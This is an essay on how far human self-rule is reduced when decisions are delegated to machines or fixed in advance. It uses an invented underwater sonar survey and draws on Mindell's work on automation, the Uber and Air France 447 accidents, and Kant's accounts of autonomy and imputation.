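# How far human autonomy is reduced when decisions are delegated or made in advance

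## Human autonomy, machine autonomy and delegated action

Human autonomy is self-rule, which means acting on principles, values or decisions that are one's own. People often decide on an action without carrying it out themselves, or long before anyone does. For example, a patient may sign instructions for a future illness, or an engineer may program a machine. Both have decided something, though apparently less than if they had acted themselves at the time. How much less is hard to say, partly because philosophers and engineers use "autonomy" to mean different things.

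In this invented example, Ana leads a seabed survey using an underwater vehicle whose sonar is loud enough to harm whales. Someone must decide when to stop the sonar. Stopping too readily leaves gaps in the map, stopping too late may injure a whale, and the survey plan doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Ana could run the survey in four ways.

- Stage A: Ana steers the vehicle live, through a cable that runs up to the ship. When she hears a whale on the hydrophone (an underwater microphone), she cuts the sonar.
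- Stage B: The vehicle steers itself and sends proposals up the cable, such as "carry on" or "go quiet for ten minutes". It acts on a proposal only if Ana approves it.
- Stage C: The vehicle has no cable and will be out of contact for a day. Before launch Ana writes a standing rule, which is an instruction fixed in advance that says what to do in each kind of situation it names. Hers says that if the hydrophone picks up a whale call from within two kilometres, the sonar goes off for an hour.
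- Stage D: The vehicle is again out of contact, but Ana has stated only a goal, to map as much as possible with as little harm to whales as possible. A learning system, trained on records of past surveys, chooses the means, including when to go quiet.

Stages B, C and D all involve delegation, in which Ana hands some or all parts of the decision to a system (it could equally be a person) and keeps some authority over it. Stage D is goal delegation, since she states the result and leaves the means open. At stages C and D the action is also removed in time, meaning that Ana settles it at one moment and the vehicle carries it out later, when she is absent and may have changed her mind. Delegation and delay can occur separately. At stage B Ana delegates with almost no delay, while somebody who resolves tonight to refuse tomorrow's drink acts ahead of time without delegating. At stage B Ana still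 has an override, which is the power to stop or change a delegated action before it is complete. She gives this up at stages C and D.

Even in the real counterparts of stage A, control was shared and computer-assisted. Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries [Excerpt]*, describes working with Jason, a cabled deep-sea vehicle that carried little more computing power than it needed to switch its lights, instruments and thrusters. When Jason held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship was doing the work. A pilot, an engineer and a navigator sat at the controls, and the chief scientist usually sat behind the pilot and directed the dive. Ana's loss should therefore be measured against control that was already shared. At stage A she has the final say over the sonar, but her decisions are carried out through several people and at least one computer.

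### Two uses of one word

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) recounts that the Greeks applied "autonomy" to cities that governed themselves. The word came to mean the self-government of a reasoning person only with Kant. His sense is moral autonomy, in which the will gives itself the moral law instead of taking its law from desire or authority. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* (Chiodo, 2021) quotes his definition, "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". Later writers widened the idea to personal autonomy, the extent to which a person directs her own life and choices, whether or not they are moral. Decisional autonomy is narrower than both and means self-rule over one particular decision. Ana might run her life entirely as she likes and still have no say over the sonar if a regulator has fixed the stopping distance for her.

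Machine autonomy is a system's ability to act for some time without human input. Formosa adopts a definition under which a computer is autonomous when it follows a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, independently of real-time human input. This definition allows any amount of earlier human input, so the vehicle at stage C counts as autonomous even while it does exactly what Ana told it to do.

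This does not imply self-rule in the human sense. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) use the term "functional autonomy" for the capacity to operate without outside control, which they ascribe to bees, buffaloes and robot vacuum cleaners. People have this capacity too, but they can also resist their impulses and ask whether a goal is worth having. On Laitinen and Sahlgren's account, machines cannot weigh new ends, and their fundamental ends come from programmers. This may not hold for every machine, but it holds for Ana's vehicle, because she supplied the goal and nothing in the arrangement requires the vehicle to assess whether the map is worth making.

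According to Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), the difference is that "autonomy" describes how a device works in engineering but is a normative term in human life. Calling the vehicle autonomous means that nobody is steering it, while calling Ana autonomous also implies that others ought to respect her choices and that a person who tricks her into silencing the sonar has wronged her.

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* finds that, in two decades of research on people working with robots, researchers who made the idea of robot autonomy precise mostly used a single scale of human involvement. Work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, also defines autonomy by human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement, and *Defining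 AI Agents* (2026) repeats the definition. The 2025 paper sets out five levels, each named for the user's role, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) lists as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

Ana is roughly an operator at stage A and clearly an approver at stage B. At stages C and D she is at most an observer, and for a day she cannot even observe. A scale of this kind therefore places the standing rule and the bare goal together at the top, because Ana takes no part in either while the vehicle runs. Yet she decided much more about the whales when she wrote the rule than when she stated the goal. The scale is a reasonable measure of the machine's independence during the trip, but using it to measure Ana's loss of autonomy gives the wrong answer.

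### More for the machine, not always less for Ana

Giving a machine more autonomy can also give its user more. Formosa argues this against Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who worried in 2019 that the growth of artificial autonomy might undermine human autonomy. He reads them as treating autonomy as a fixed stock, so that whatever a machine gains, a person must lose. In his example, Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around unaided, wants a cup of tea while she reads her novel. She could steer a remote-controlled robot across the room and around the cat, but she would have to put the novel down to do it. A robot that finds its own way would choose the route itself, leaving her free to keep reading while it fetches the tea.

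The story depends on Sally not caring about the route. Much of what Ana does at stage A is like choosing that route. If most of her attention goes to keeping the vehicle off the rocks, she has little left for the hydrophone and may miss the whale. At stage B the vehicle avoids the rocks itself, so she can listen. The vehicle has become more autonomous, and her decisional autonomy over the sonar may well have increased too.

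Stage C is a clearer case. The vehicle gets better navigation software and picks its own path across the site instead of following lines that Ana plotted, but the rule about whales stays the same, word for word. The machine's autonomy rises, while Ana's share in the decision to stop does not change. A machine also doesn't have to be clever to be autonomous in this sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a capable agent pause for feedback at regular intervals, and they can let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. So the vehicle at stage C may be a cruder machine than the one at stage B.

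Even so, Formosa holds that a person loses some autonomy whenever she hands over an important decision, such as by letting a robot choose her child's school. She loses it even if she opted in and the robot chooses well, because she has less control over something that matters in her life. The decision about the whales is important in this way for Ana, who cares about them. A colleague who regarded the whales as a nuisance would give up little autonomy at stage D if importance depends on what a person cares about, but as much as Ana if it depends on what is at stake. Formosa leans towards the second view when he counts moral decisions as clearly important.

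### Control, ownership and answerability

People tend to treat three questions about Ana's autonomy as one: how much control she has, whether the decision is hers, and whether she is accountable for it. At stage A the answers usually match, which is probably why people seldom separate the questions.

Control is the ability to make things go one way rather than another. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the point that an agent can be in control while outside forces act on her, and gives the example of a footballer who uses the wind to bend a free kick. Similarly, Ana is in control at stage A even though she does not command the currents. At stage B, she has formal authority but little actual control if she approves sixty proposals an hour without reading them. People tend to over-rely on automated advice, and Formosa notes that someone who always follows the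 machine has in practice left it to act with little or no oversight.

Ana can control the sonar without the decision being hers. If her employer had forbidden her to stop it for any whale, she would still have her hand on the switch at stage A, and so as much control as ever, but the decision to carry on would be the employer's. The reverse happens in hospitals. Health Care Ethics USA describes frail elderly patients who have decisional capacity but lack what Bart Collopy calls "executional capacity", meaning they can make decisions but cannot carry them out. When a nurse acts on such a patient's instructions, the decision is still the patient's.

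Ana at stage C resembles the patient, except that the patient can object when the nurse gets it wrong. Ana cannot object for a day, and her rule covers only the situations she thought of. Mindell, who regards programming as human intention carried out later, made a related point about driverless cars in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*. He said that full autonomy presumes engineers who have completely understood the task and its surroundings before the trip begins. In Ana's case, suppose a mother and calf pass silently close to the vehicle. The sonar stays on, as the rule requires. The outcome is Ana's in the sense that she decided on the rule, but she never decided anything about these two animals. Philosophers have no agreed test to settle this. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) notes the wide range of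 competing accounts of what makes desires and values an agent's own.

How to run the survey remains Ana's decision at every stage, provided that nobody imposed the arrangement on her. This is a second-order decision, a decision about who or what will decide. Wheeler uses "meta-autonomy" for an act in which an agent deliberately gives up control to get a result she wants, as when tennis players spin a racquet to see who serves. The players do not control how the racquet lands, but nobody has taken anything from them.

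The person answerable for a machine's actions may neither control nor own it, as a fatal accident shows. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking. Wheeler explains that this function was off because the engineers feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. The safety driver at the wheel was supposed to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert her, and the police concluded that she had most likely been watching a streamed television programme.

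The driver had some control, since she had a wheel and a brake, but the engineers had decided well before that night that the car should not brake by itself. Chesterman lists five possible answers to the question of who should be held responsible for the death: Uber, the driver, the company that made the AI system, the car itself and no one. He adds that "no one" strikes most observers as wrong. A responsibility gap is a case in which "no one" would be the right answer, because a system has caused harm and no human meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Wheeler rules out the car because it lacks the kind of autonomy that would make it blameworthy, and doubts that any single principle will pick among the remaining answers.

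Chiodo suspects that people hand decisions to machines partly to escape blame, using the machines as scapegoats. Her examples from university life include a scoring system for publications that her university still uses even though it handles exceptions badly. These examples show that people tolerate a faulty automatic system, but not why. Still, the temptation to shift blame is easy to imagine. If a whale dies at stage D, Ana can say that the system chose the moment, and she will be right about control. She will still have something to answer for, because she set the goal, knew that she would be out of contact and launched anyway.

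### A thesis about degrees

The four stages suggest that delegation shifts and reduces human self-rule by degrees, but does not abolish it. Self-rule shifts because Ana decides the evening before instead of when the whale comes, and she chooses a rule or a goal instead of whether to use the switch. It is reduced because she can no longer respond to the particular whale that comes that day, based on what she would have heard. Even at stage D she keeps some self-rule, because she chose the goal and chose to delegate.

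The thesis could fail because self-rule might be all or nothing, so that it cannot be reduced by degrees. It could also fail because the self-rule left at stage D might belong mostly to the people who built and trained the system, in which case human self-rule would survive but Ana's would not. Her second-order decision does little to rule this out, since a person can freely choose to hand over nearly everything.

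"Graded ethical decisional autonomy" would be a natural name for what Ana has more of at stage A than at stage D. It is not an established term, though each of its parts has a literature. Wheeler argues that autonomy comes in degrees because it rests on several aspects of control that can each vary, but his argument is about machines and needs further support before it can be applied to a person's control over her own choices. The ethical part goes back to Kant. The decisional part belongs to medical ethics, where *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* asks which patients should have "decisional authority" over their own treatment. A doctor needs a yes-or-no answer to that question to know whether to operate, and a graded notion does not provide one.

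## Mindell's account: a program is a human decision carried out later

David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, argues that a programmer's intentions still shape what a machine does long after she has finished programming it. If he is right, Ana still has a part in the decision about the whales after the vehicle leaves the ship at stage C. Mindell has worked on undersea robots for about twenty-five years and also flies aircraft. His book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) is about how people have used automation in the deep sea, the air and space.

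In a talk at Google in the month the book came out, Mindell described programming as putting human intention and human views of the world into software that is "later executed at some future date". *Human, Remote, Autonomous*, the book's opening chapter, applies the idea to a spacecraft that lands "automatically". Mindell suggests that the programmers control the landing through instructions they wrote months or even years before. He adds that "we may need to update our notions of 'control'".

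The chapter begins with a programmers' decision that turned out badly. On 1 June 2009 ice clogged the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The computers could have kept flying the plane without the readings, but their programmers had decided that they should not. The automated system switched itself off, and two surprised pilots had to fly a large airliner by hand, at night and in bad weather, which they had not done recently. The aircraft was straight and level when they took over, but about a minute later they lost control, and more than two hundred people died.

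On Mindell's reading, the pilots were dealing with other people as well as a machine. He writes that designers and programmers are "still present inside it" and that operating an automated system can be "like cooperating with a ghost". In the talk he said that the computers could have used an internal model of the aircraft's flight to hold it steady for quite a while as the crew worked out what had gone wrong. The switch-off was therefore the programmers' choice, much like the Uber engineers' choice to disable emergency braking. But they chose it as a general policy for bad airspeed data on every flight, without knowing anything about these pilots or this storm.

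### Three myths and four questions

Mindell thinks three myths obscure the role of people in such systems. One is the myth of linear progress, the idea that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote control and then to full autonomy. He argues that crewed, remote and autonomous vehicles develop together and change one another. For example, robotic techniques for servicing spacecraft changed how astronauts serviced the Hubble Space Telescope, and some of the newest undersea vehicles switch between remote control and operating autonomously.

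Automation tends to change a task, and it often adds work. The belief that machines take over human jobs one for one is the myth of replacement. People first imagined railways as a replacement for horses, but trains were poor substitutes and proved most useful when people did new things with them. In MIT News' *Q&A* from 2017, Mindell gives the example of the US Air Force's Predator drones, which were planned as aircraft that would fly without human help but ended up needing hundreds of people to operate them.

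Mindell argues that a machine with no human direction would be useless, and that one can find a "wrapper of human control" around any apparently autonomous system. He accepts that machines act alone for certain periods, but rejects the myth of full autonomy, which is that a robot can operate entirely on its own. In the search for flight 447, for example, torpedo-shaped vehicles with no cable scanned the seafloor two miles down. Each returned regularly to the ship for three hours while engineers collected its data, charged its batteries and loaded a new search plan. After five days the engineers noticed a cluster of fragments in the sonar images. They reprogrammed the vehicles to go back and photograph the place from about thirty feet, and the photographs showed the wreck. The vehicles searched alone, but people decided where they would search next and what counted as wreckage.

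Mindell also quotes a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, saying that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is. Goldsmith, in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, reproduces the surrounding passage about commanders who distrust their robots. The Board blamed this distrust partly on the habit of treating autonomy as a "black box", which sets commanders against the computer. A covering memorandum in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) says the value of these systems lies in extending human capability, not in directly replacing people.

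That much agrees with Mindell. But the Board was asking for more autonomy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). It thought the Pentagon was underusing the technology and should use it "more aggressively", with human operators supervising every system at some level. The report therefore supports Mindell's claim that people are always somewhere in the system, but gives less support to his claim that people restrict autonomy as machines move from the laboratory into places where lives and expensive equipment are at stake.

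Observers easily miss the people involved when nobody is sitting in the vehicle. Stayton (2015), in *Driverless Dreams*, an MIT thesis that Mindell co-supervised, describes an empty car that lurched down Broadway in New York in August 1925 while a man in a car behind controlled it by radio. A similar "Phantom Auto" toured Milwaukee a year later, and newspapers wrote about it as if it drove itself. Mindell therefore asks where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when, instead of "manned or unmanned?", which he thinks is the wrong question.

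These questions separate Ana's stages better than a scale of machine autonomy does. The answers to "who" (Ana) and "where" (on the ship) are the same at stages A and C, but the answers to "what" and "when" differ. At stage A she listens and works the switch while the whale is there. At stage C she writes a rule before the whale arrives.

### Armstrong and the "perfect five"

In the popular story of the first Moon landing, Neil Armstrong switches off the computer at the last minute and lands by hand to avoid a crater. Mindell, whose previous book was about the Apollo computers, says that this is wrong. Armstrong moved from a highly automated mode, in which he could shift the landing point about as if with a cursor, to a less automated one. In this second mode he controlled the spacecraft's attitude with his right hand and its rate of descent with a switch at his left, and the computer still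 carried out his commands. (The old story is hard to shake off. The conclusion of Mindell's own book, which he read aloud at the end of the talk, has Armstrong "turning off the automation".)

The Apollo engineers first imagined an interface with two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home. Soviet spacecraft of the time were closer to this and left little for the crew to do. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, Mindell attributes this to the Soviet designers' less advanced technology, which relied on analogue computers. NASA's digital computer was sophisticated enough to share control with an astronaut. Mindell calls the ideal a "perfect five" on a scale from one (fully manual) to ten (fully automatic). At five, a person can trust the automation, see what it is doing, and turn parts of it on or off as needed.

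Armstrong had two advantages over Ana at stage C. He could see the crater, and he could change how much he was delegating during the landing. He could make that change only because engineers had built both modes into the spacecraft well beforehand. Decisions made in advance can therefore give the person on the spot more control, as the engineers' did by adding to Armstrong's options, or less, as those of flight 447's programmers did by reducing the pilots' options.

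Mindell met the same issue when he helped Aurora Flight Sciences build an autonomous cargo helicopter. A Marine on the ground, who was not a pilot and would have only fifteen minutes of training, had to be able to work with it. The engineers asked people in that job how they would feel about a helicopter that picked its own landing place. All of them had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, and they were horrified at the thought of a ten-ton machine bearing down on them at a hundred knots. So the team gave the Marine a few simple commands, such as abort, circle or choose another landing zone. The Marine had about a minute to use them. The helicopter flew successfully in 2014, and the *Wall Street Journal* headlined its story "Navy Drones With a Mind of Their Own".

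A less obvious case is the space shuttle, which had an automatic landing system, although no crew ever let it land the shuttle. The system worked out a flight path and displayed it to the commander, who followed it with a joystick. The computer settled much of what to do, and a human carried it out. The commander could depart from the path at any moment, so he kept an override that Ana lacks at stage C. But the fact that he was steering is only weak evidence that he had chosen the path himself.

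### Distance in space and distance in time

Jason, the cabled vehicle that Mindell worked with at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, let him distinguish acting at a distance from acting in advance. Its operators sat on a ship and saw the seafloor on screens with no noticeable delay. Mindell compares the vehicle to a telescope, because its users looked through it and forgot about it. If someone bumped a chair in the control room, the person sitting in it might briefly believe that Jason had hit a rock.

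In 1997 Mindell visited a shipwreck in a US Navy research submarine, near a reef called Skerki Bank about seventy miles north-west of Sicily. Jason then surveyed the site under computer control, along lines a metre apart. The seafloor had looked flat to Mindell through the submarine's window, but the map made from Jason's data showed a gentle crescent, a few centimetres high, where the hull lay buried. An archaeologist on board said that the team had done in four hours what had taken him seven years at his last site. Goldberg, in *Countering singularity sensationalism*, a review that covers Mindell's book, notes that cabled robots are more agile than crewed submarines and can stay down longer, although some oceanographers still insist on going in person. Mindell thinks that staying on the ship changes some things, including the risk and the experience. But people on the ship seem to lose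 little control over what happens on the seabed if the cable is good.

The same expedition included a decision made in advance, which Mindell tells as a story about leadership. Before the dive, he and Robert Ballard, the chief scientist, planned search lines for the submarine. Ballard told him to stick to the lines, because he would never finish if he chased every sonar target. An hour or two into the dive, the lieutenant at the sonar noticed a blob a few pixels across that did not look like rock, and he recommended leaving the line. Mindell agreed, and they found the wreck, with more than a hundred ancient jars on the sand.

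Ballard's instruction would have been right for most blobs. Mindell could set it aside because he was there to hear why this blob was different. A vehicle programmed only to follow the lines would have carried on. The engineers might still have spotted the target later in the recorded data and sent the vehicle back, as the searchers for flight 447 did. A rule without exceptions therefore does less harm when somebody can act on the results and try again. Ana can't do this, because if her survey injures a whale, repeating the survey won't undo the injury.

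Operators of the Mars rovers can try a command again if it fails, but they have to wait to find out. Mindell gives the signal time as about twenty minutes each way, so an operator may wait forty minutes to learn that a command has worked. That is too slow to steer around a rock as Jason's pilot could. The team on Earth builds up a picture of the landscape, partly on large paper maps, and then sends instructions. The rover uses some autonomous functions at certain times, but Mindell insists that it does no geology of its own. In a passage from the book reproduced in Goodreads' *Our Robots, Ourselves Quotes*, he writes that great distances in space "force us to spread out cognition over time".

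The team on Earth cannot take back a command in time after sending it. But they can use its result to choose the next one, so each decision made in advance covers only a short stretch of the rover's activity, whereas Ana's single rule has to cover a day. The length of the delay probably matters less than how much must happen before the person can decide again.

### What Kinsey's vehicles took for granted

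James Kinsey, an engineering scientist, arrived at Mindell's old laboratory about twenty years after him with plans for much more autonomous vehicles. He wanted them to find hydrothermal vents, openings in the seafloor that release hot water. He built probabilistic models of how plumes from the vents spread through the ocean, and tried to instruct the vehicles to follow faint traces of a plume back to its source.

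Over time Kinsey came to think he had pursued the wrong kind of autonomy. In exploration, the tasks are poorly defined and the surroundings keep changing. His programs relied on assumptions about how the world worked, which might not hold in a new place, where people could see more. He told Mindell that such a design requires the vehicle to understand "a lot of context that may not be available to it". People on the ship also found the vehicle hard to follow. If it suddenly turned south-west, they could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or was following its program. Kinsey remarked that people like to know where their equipment is, especially when it is expensive.

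This is one engineer's judgement, reported by Mindell, not a measured comparison between vehicles. Still, it raises a problem for the idea that a program is a human decision carried out later. A person can assume something without ever having thought about it, but to decide it she must have considered it, at least in general terms.

Ana's standing rule contains both. She decided that a whale within two kilometres is too close, but the vehicle has to estimate the distance. Suppose it does this from the loudness of the call, using a figure for how sound usually fades in seawater. At this site, a layer of water carries sound unusually well. A whale ten kilometres away therefore seems close, so the vehicle turns its sonar off for an hour, then for another, and Ana gets back a map full of gaps. The vehicle has followed her program exactly, but she never decided to give up half the map for a whale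 in no danger.

Mindell's account is therefore most convincing for the parts of a program that somebody thought about. The other parts also come from a person and take effect later, but they are more like oversights than decisions. An oversight can still be Ana's fault if she ought to have checked the water, but it is not an exercise of her self-rule.

### His forecast about driverless cars

In 2015 Mindell applied these lessons to cars. He said in MIT News' *Robots and us* that full automation had "proven to be a loser of an approach" in other fields, and he predicted that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful, for both technical and social reasons. He said people would not be comfortable handing something as basic as driving to a large, opaque corporation. He expected fully autonomous vehicles in niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases. At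 Google he said he could not picture a fully autonomous car without a red stop button, because leaving it out would imply that the person in the car had nothing to add.

In *Missing Engagement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complained that he had looked over dozens of reviews in the seventy-five days since publication and found no thoughtful reply from anyone who expected rapid automation. Some readers then replied in the comments. One objected that Mindell was holding driverless cars to a standard of perfection, when they need only do better than human drivers on roads where more than 32,000 Americans had died in 2013. Mindell had said in another interview that there was no evidence yet that the cars would save lives, and that statistics about human error leave out how well people cope when a traffic light fails or someone has knocked over a stop sign. That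 was a fair reply in 2015, because driverless cars were not yet in wide use and nobody could measure their safety record.

Another reader pointed out that removing the pilot from an airliner would not cut the cost of a flight by much, but a car that needs no driver would be enormously valuable to everyone who cannot drive. This objection is more damaging to Mindell's forecast because he said he was arguing from forty years of examples, not from first principles. Most of those examples involve costly machines and highly trained operators, so they show what people do when keeping an expert in charge is worth the expense. With a taxi, the driver's wages are a large part of what the company hopes to save.

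The forecast has held up badly on whether cars need someone in the driver's seat. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. It operates on public streets in ordinary traffic, well outside the niches that Mindell named. Mindell had already become more cautious about timing by 2019, when he told MIT News that it might take "the better part of this century" to learn how to build robust autonomy into safety-critical systems at scale. He also said that the companies were discovering how much they depended on roads, signs and other infrastructure.

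His more general claim, that there are people somewhere in the system, still holds. Waymo's staff advise a car remotely when its software cannot decide what to do, and its engineers determined most of the car's behaviour before the trip. Mindell's questions therefore have clear answers even when the driver's seat is empty. The passenger chooses where to go but has very little say in how the car drives. She may not mind, just as Formosa's Sally did not mind which route the robot took to the tea. But knowing that engineers made the choices would not console a passenger who did mind.

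### Human input is not yet self-rule

Mindell's working definition of machine autonomy covers any means, designed by people, of turning sensor data into plans and actions that serve a purpose. He mentions that philosophers and doctors also discuss the autonomy of individuals, but he doesn't pursue the subject. He does not claim that a person who programs a machine remains self-ruling while it runs, and his account becomes doubtful only when somebody uses it to show this.

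One problem is that human input is too easy to find. Asked about weapons after the Google talk, Mindell called landmines autonomous weapons "without a lot of discrimination". Somebody made the mine and somebody laid it, so its explosion is the delayed result of human decisions. Yet the soldier who buried it made no decision about the particular person who steps on it ten years later. Mindell also holds that software whose actions nobody could have predicted still acts within limits that its creators set. That may be true, but the limits can be narrow, as in Ana's standing rule, or very wide, as when she gives a learning system only a goal. Her intentions are present in both cases, but how much of the decision she has kept depends on what her instructions settled and what they left open.

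In the Defense Science Board's comparison, a soldier is not fully autonomous because he depends on orders, supplies and other people. But he can refuse an order he thinks is wrong, or obey one because he agrees with it, and this is much closer to what philosophers mean by autonomy. A person can therefore depend on others and still govern himself. Ana's vehicle operates inside a similar wrapper of control, but it cannot refuse or obey orders for reasons like the soldier's.

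Supplying the input does not make a person self-ruling either. Suppose a regulator dictates the distance of two kilometres, and Ana thinks it much too short but types it in because she would otherwise lose her permit. Ana is still on the ship, writing a rule before the launch, so for the programming of the vehicle, the questions of where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when have the same answers as before. The program is also identical, but the judgement about how close is too close is now the regulator's.

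## Kant's autonomy and whether it can be reduced by degrees

If Ana types in the regulator's two kilometres only to keep her permit, Immanuel Kant would say she is acting on a heteronomous rule, one whose authority comes from outside her own reason. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasts autonomy, in which the will gives itself the law, with heteronomy, in which the law comes from something the person wants. Such a law is always conditional, because it requires a person to do one thing only if she wants another. In Kant's example, someone who thinks he ought not to lie if he wants to keep his good name is following a heteronomous rule, while someone who thinks he ought not to lie even if no disgrace would follow is giving himself the law.

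The kind of rule Ana is following does not depend on who set the distance. If she entered the regulator's figure because she thinks every survey team ought to keep to a common limit, she would be acting on a law of her own in Kant's sense.

Kant thought that earlier moral philosophers had all failed because they saw that duty binds people to laws, but did not see that people are subject only to laws that come from their own will. If a law comes from anywhere else, a person needs some further motive to obey it, such as fear or hope of reward, and the law does not bind anyone who lacks that motive. A moral law binds everyone regardless of what they want, so Kant concluded that it must come from each person's own will, so far as that will is rational. The law each person wills must still hold for everyone. Kant's test of a maxim, the rule a person actually acts on, is therefore whether she could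 will it as a law for everybody.

Autonomy in this sense belongs to every rational being, and Kant makes it the ground of human dignity. He distinguishes dignity from price, which belongs to things that an equivalent could replace. It would make little sense to say that one person has somewhat more of this autonomy than another, or that a person has more of it at one time than at another. An honest person and a liar both have it, since the liar's own reason also forbids the lie. Neither programming the vehicle nor going to sleep would reduce Ana's moral autonomy, so she has exactly as much of it at stage D as at stage A.

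Kant's readers disagree about how his terms apply to particular acts. Christine Korsgaard contrasts paying taxes heteronomously, to avoid a penalty, with paying them autonomously, because it is right. *About the Groundwork* finds Kant's text too unclear to settle her dispute with Thomas Hill, another Kant scholar. If Korsgaard is right, some of Ana's acts may be autonomous and others heteronomous, but this would depend on her reasons for acting. She can have good or bad reasons both for flicking a switch and for writing a rule.

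Kant's autonomy also doesn't determine which limit Ana should set. He counts an action as permissible if it is compatible with the autonomy of the will, and limits of two and three kilometres may both meet that test. He doesn't give whales the standing of persons, since the *Groundwork* classes beings without reason as things with only relative worth. He did think that people have duties concerning animals, but he derived them from people's duties to themselves. So if Ana loses self-rule by choosing one stage over another, she must lose it in some sense other than Kant's moral autonomy.

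### Self-mastery and imputation

Kant did recognise degrees in two related matters: how well a person masters herself, and how far a deed counts as hers.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes autonomy from "autocracy" (6:383 in the standard German edition). A holy being, who could not feel tempted to do wrong, would need only autonomy. Human beings do feel tempted, so they also need autocracy, the power to master inclinations that resist the moral law. Baxley's *Virtue, self-mastery, and the autocracy of practical reason* compares the two to branches of government. Autonomy is the legislative power, which everyone has, and autocracy is the executive power, which people acquire through self-discipline.

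At 6:383, Kant describes perfect virtue as an ideal that people can only keep approaching, but he does not say outright that autocracy comes in degrees. Baxley finds a clearer statement of that idea in notes from Kant's lectures, according to which a person becomes freer as she becomes more disciplined.

Delegation does not obviously reduce self-mastery. Suppose Ana's employer pays a bonus for a complete map. At stage A, with a whale calling and an hour of the survey left, she has to resist the wish to carry on. At stage C, she wrote the rule the evening before, when the wish was weaker, and the vehicle has no wishes to resist. She is still as able to master herself, but she has to do it less often.

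Kant's example of someone who proves his freedom in the highest degree suggests a more serious loss. The man has firmly resolved on some enjoyment, whatever he must sacrifice for it. Yet he gives it up without hesitation, though very reluctantly, when he finds that it would make him neglect an official duty or a sick father. He shows his freedom by abandoning a settled plan once he learns what it would mean. Ana could do the same with the survey plan at stage A, but at stage C she has made it impossible for herself to abandon the plan.

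Kant also denied that virtue is merely a habit of acting well. If the habit does not come from firm principles that the person keeps refining, he writes, it resembles any other "mechanical arrangement" and is "neither armed for all circumstances" nor safe against new temptations. He was writing about people, and his point about temptation doesn't apply to Ana's vehicle. But her standing rule, like such a habit, doesn't prepare the vehicle for all circumstances.

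To impute an action to someone is to judge that she was its author, or free cause. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, which opens the same work of 1797, Kant defines a person as someone who can have actions imputed to her and a thing as whatever cannot. The vehicle is a thing by this definition, so nobody can impute a whale's death to it. At 6:228 he states that imputation has degrees. Someone deserves more credit for a good deed when the natural obstacles were greater and duty required less of her, as when she rescues a complete stranger at considerable sacrifice. She deserves more blame for a wrong when she could easily have avoided it and duty plainly forbade it. The degree of imputation therefore depends partly on whether she acted in passion or with cool deliberation.

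This makes it harder to claim that deciding well in advance lessens blame. Ana writes her rule in a quiet cabin, with an evening to think. Suppose she sets the distance too short because she wants to finish on schedule. By Kant's standard, the wrong is more fully hers than if she had been slow to reach the switch at stage A while an engineer shouted at her.

Kant also holds that the bad results of an action can be imputed to a person who acted wrongly, but not to one who did their duty. If Ana took proper care over her rule and a whale dies in a way she could not have foreseen, she is not answerable for the death. She may be answerable if she skipped a check she ought to have made, such as how sound travels at this site. Kant calls an unintentional but imputable wrong a "fault", so her lack of bad intent would not clear her. On this view, her answerability depends mostly on how she wrote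 the rule, and hardly at all on how far away she was when the vehicle followed it.

Some critics have argued that Kant cannot allow degrees of responsibility. Blöser (2015), in *Degrees of Responsibility in Kant's Practical Philosophy*, replies by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. A person is either accountable or not, but praise or blame for a particular action can come in degrees. Ana is thus fully accountable at every stage, even if she deserves more blame for one whale than for another.

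These degrees are for judging conduct, and a person who uses them to give herself permission in advance abuses them. Frierson (2018) imagines someone who, while deciding whether to take a chicken, tells himself that he may because he has been drugged and so is not wholly responsible. Frierson calls this a sort of excuse-making. Ana would be doing much the same if she told herself before the launch that whatever the vehicle did would be only partly her doing.

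### The pastor who has a conscience for me

Even if moral autonomy cannot shrink, a person can still fail to use it. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant complains of people who are able to think for themselves but let others do it, out of laziness or cowardice. He says they need not trouble themselves if they can rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a physician for their diet.

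Kant's objection to relying on others goes too far as a general rule. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, points out that people routinely pay experts and that the division of labour makes sense. According to the chapter, the pastor is a better example than the physician, because there does seem to be something wrong with letting somebody else do the work of one's conscience.

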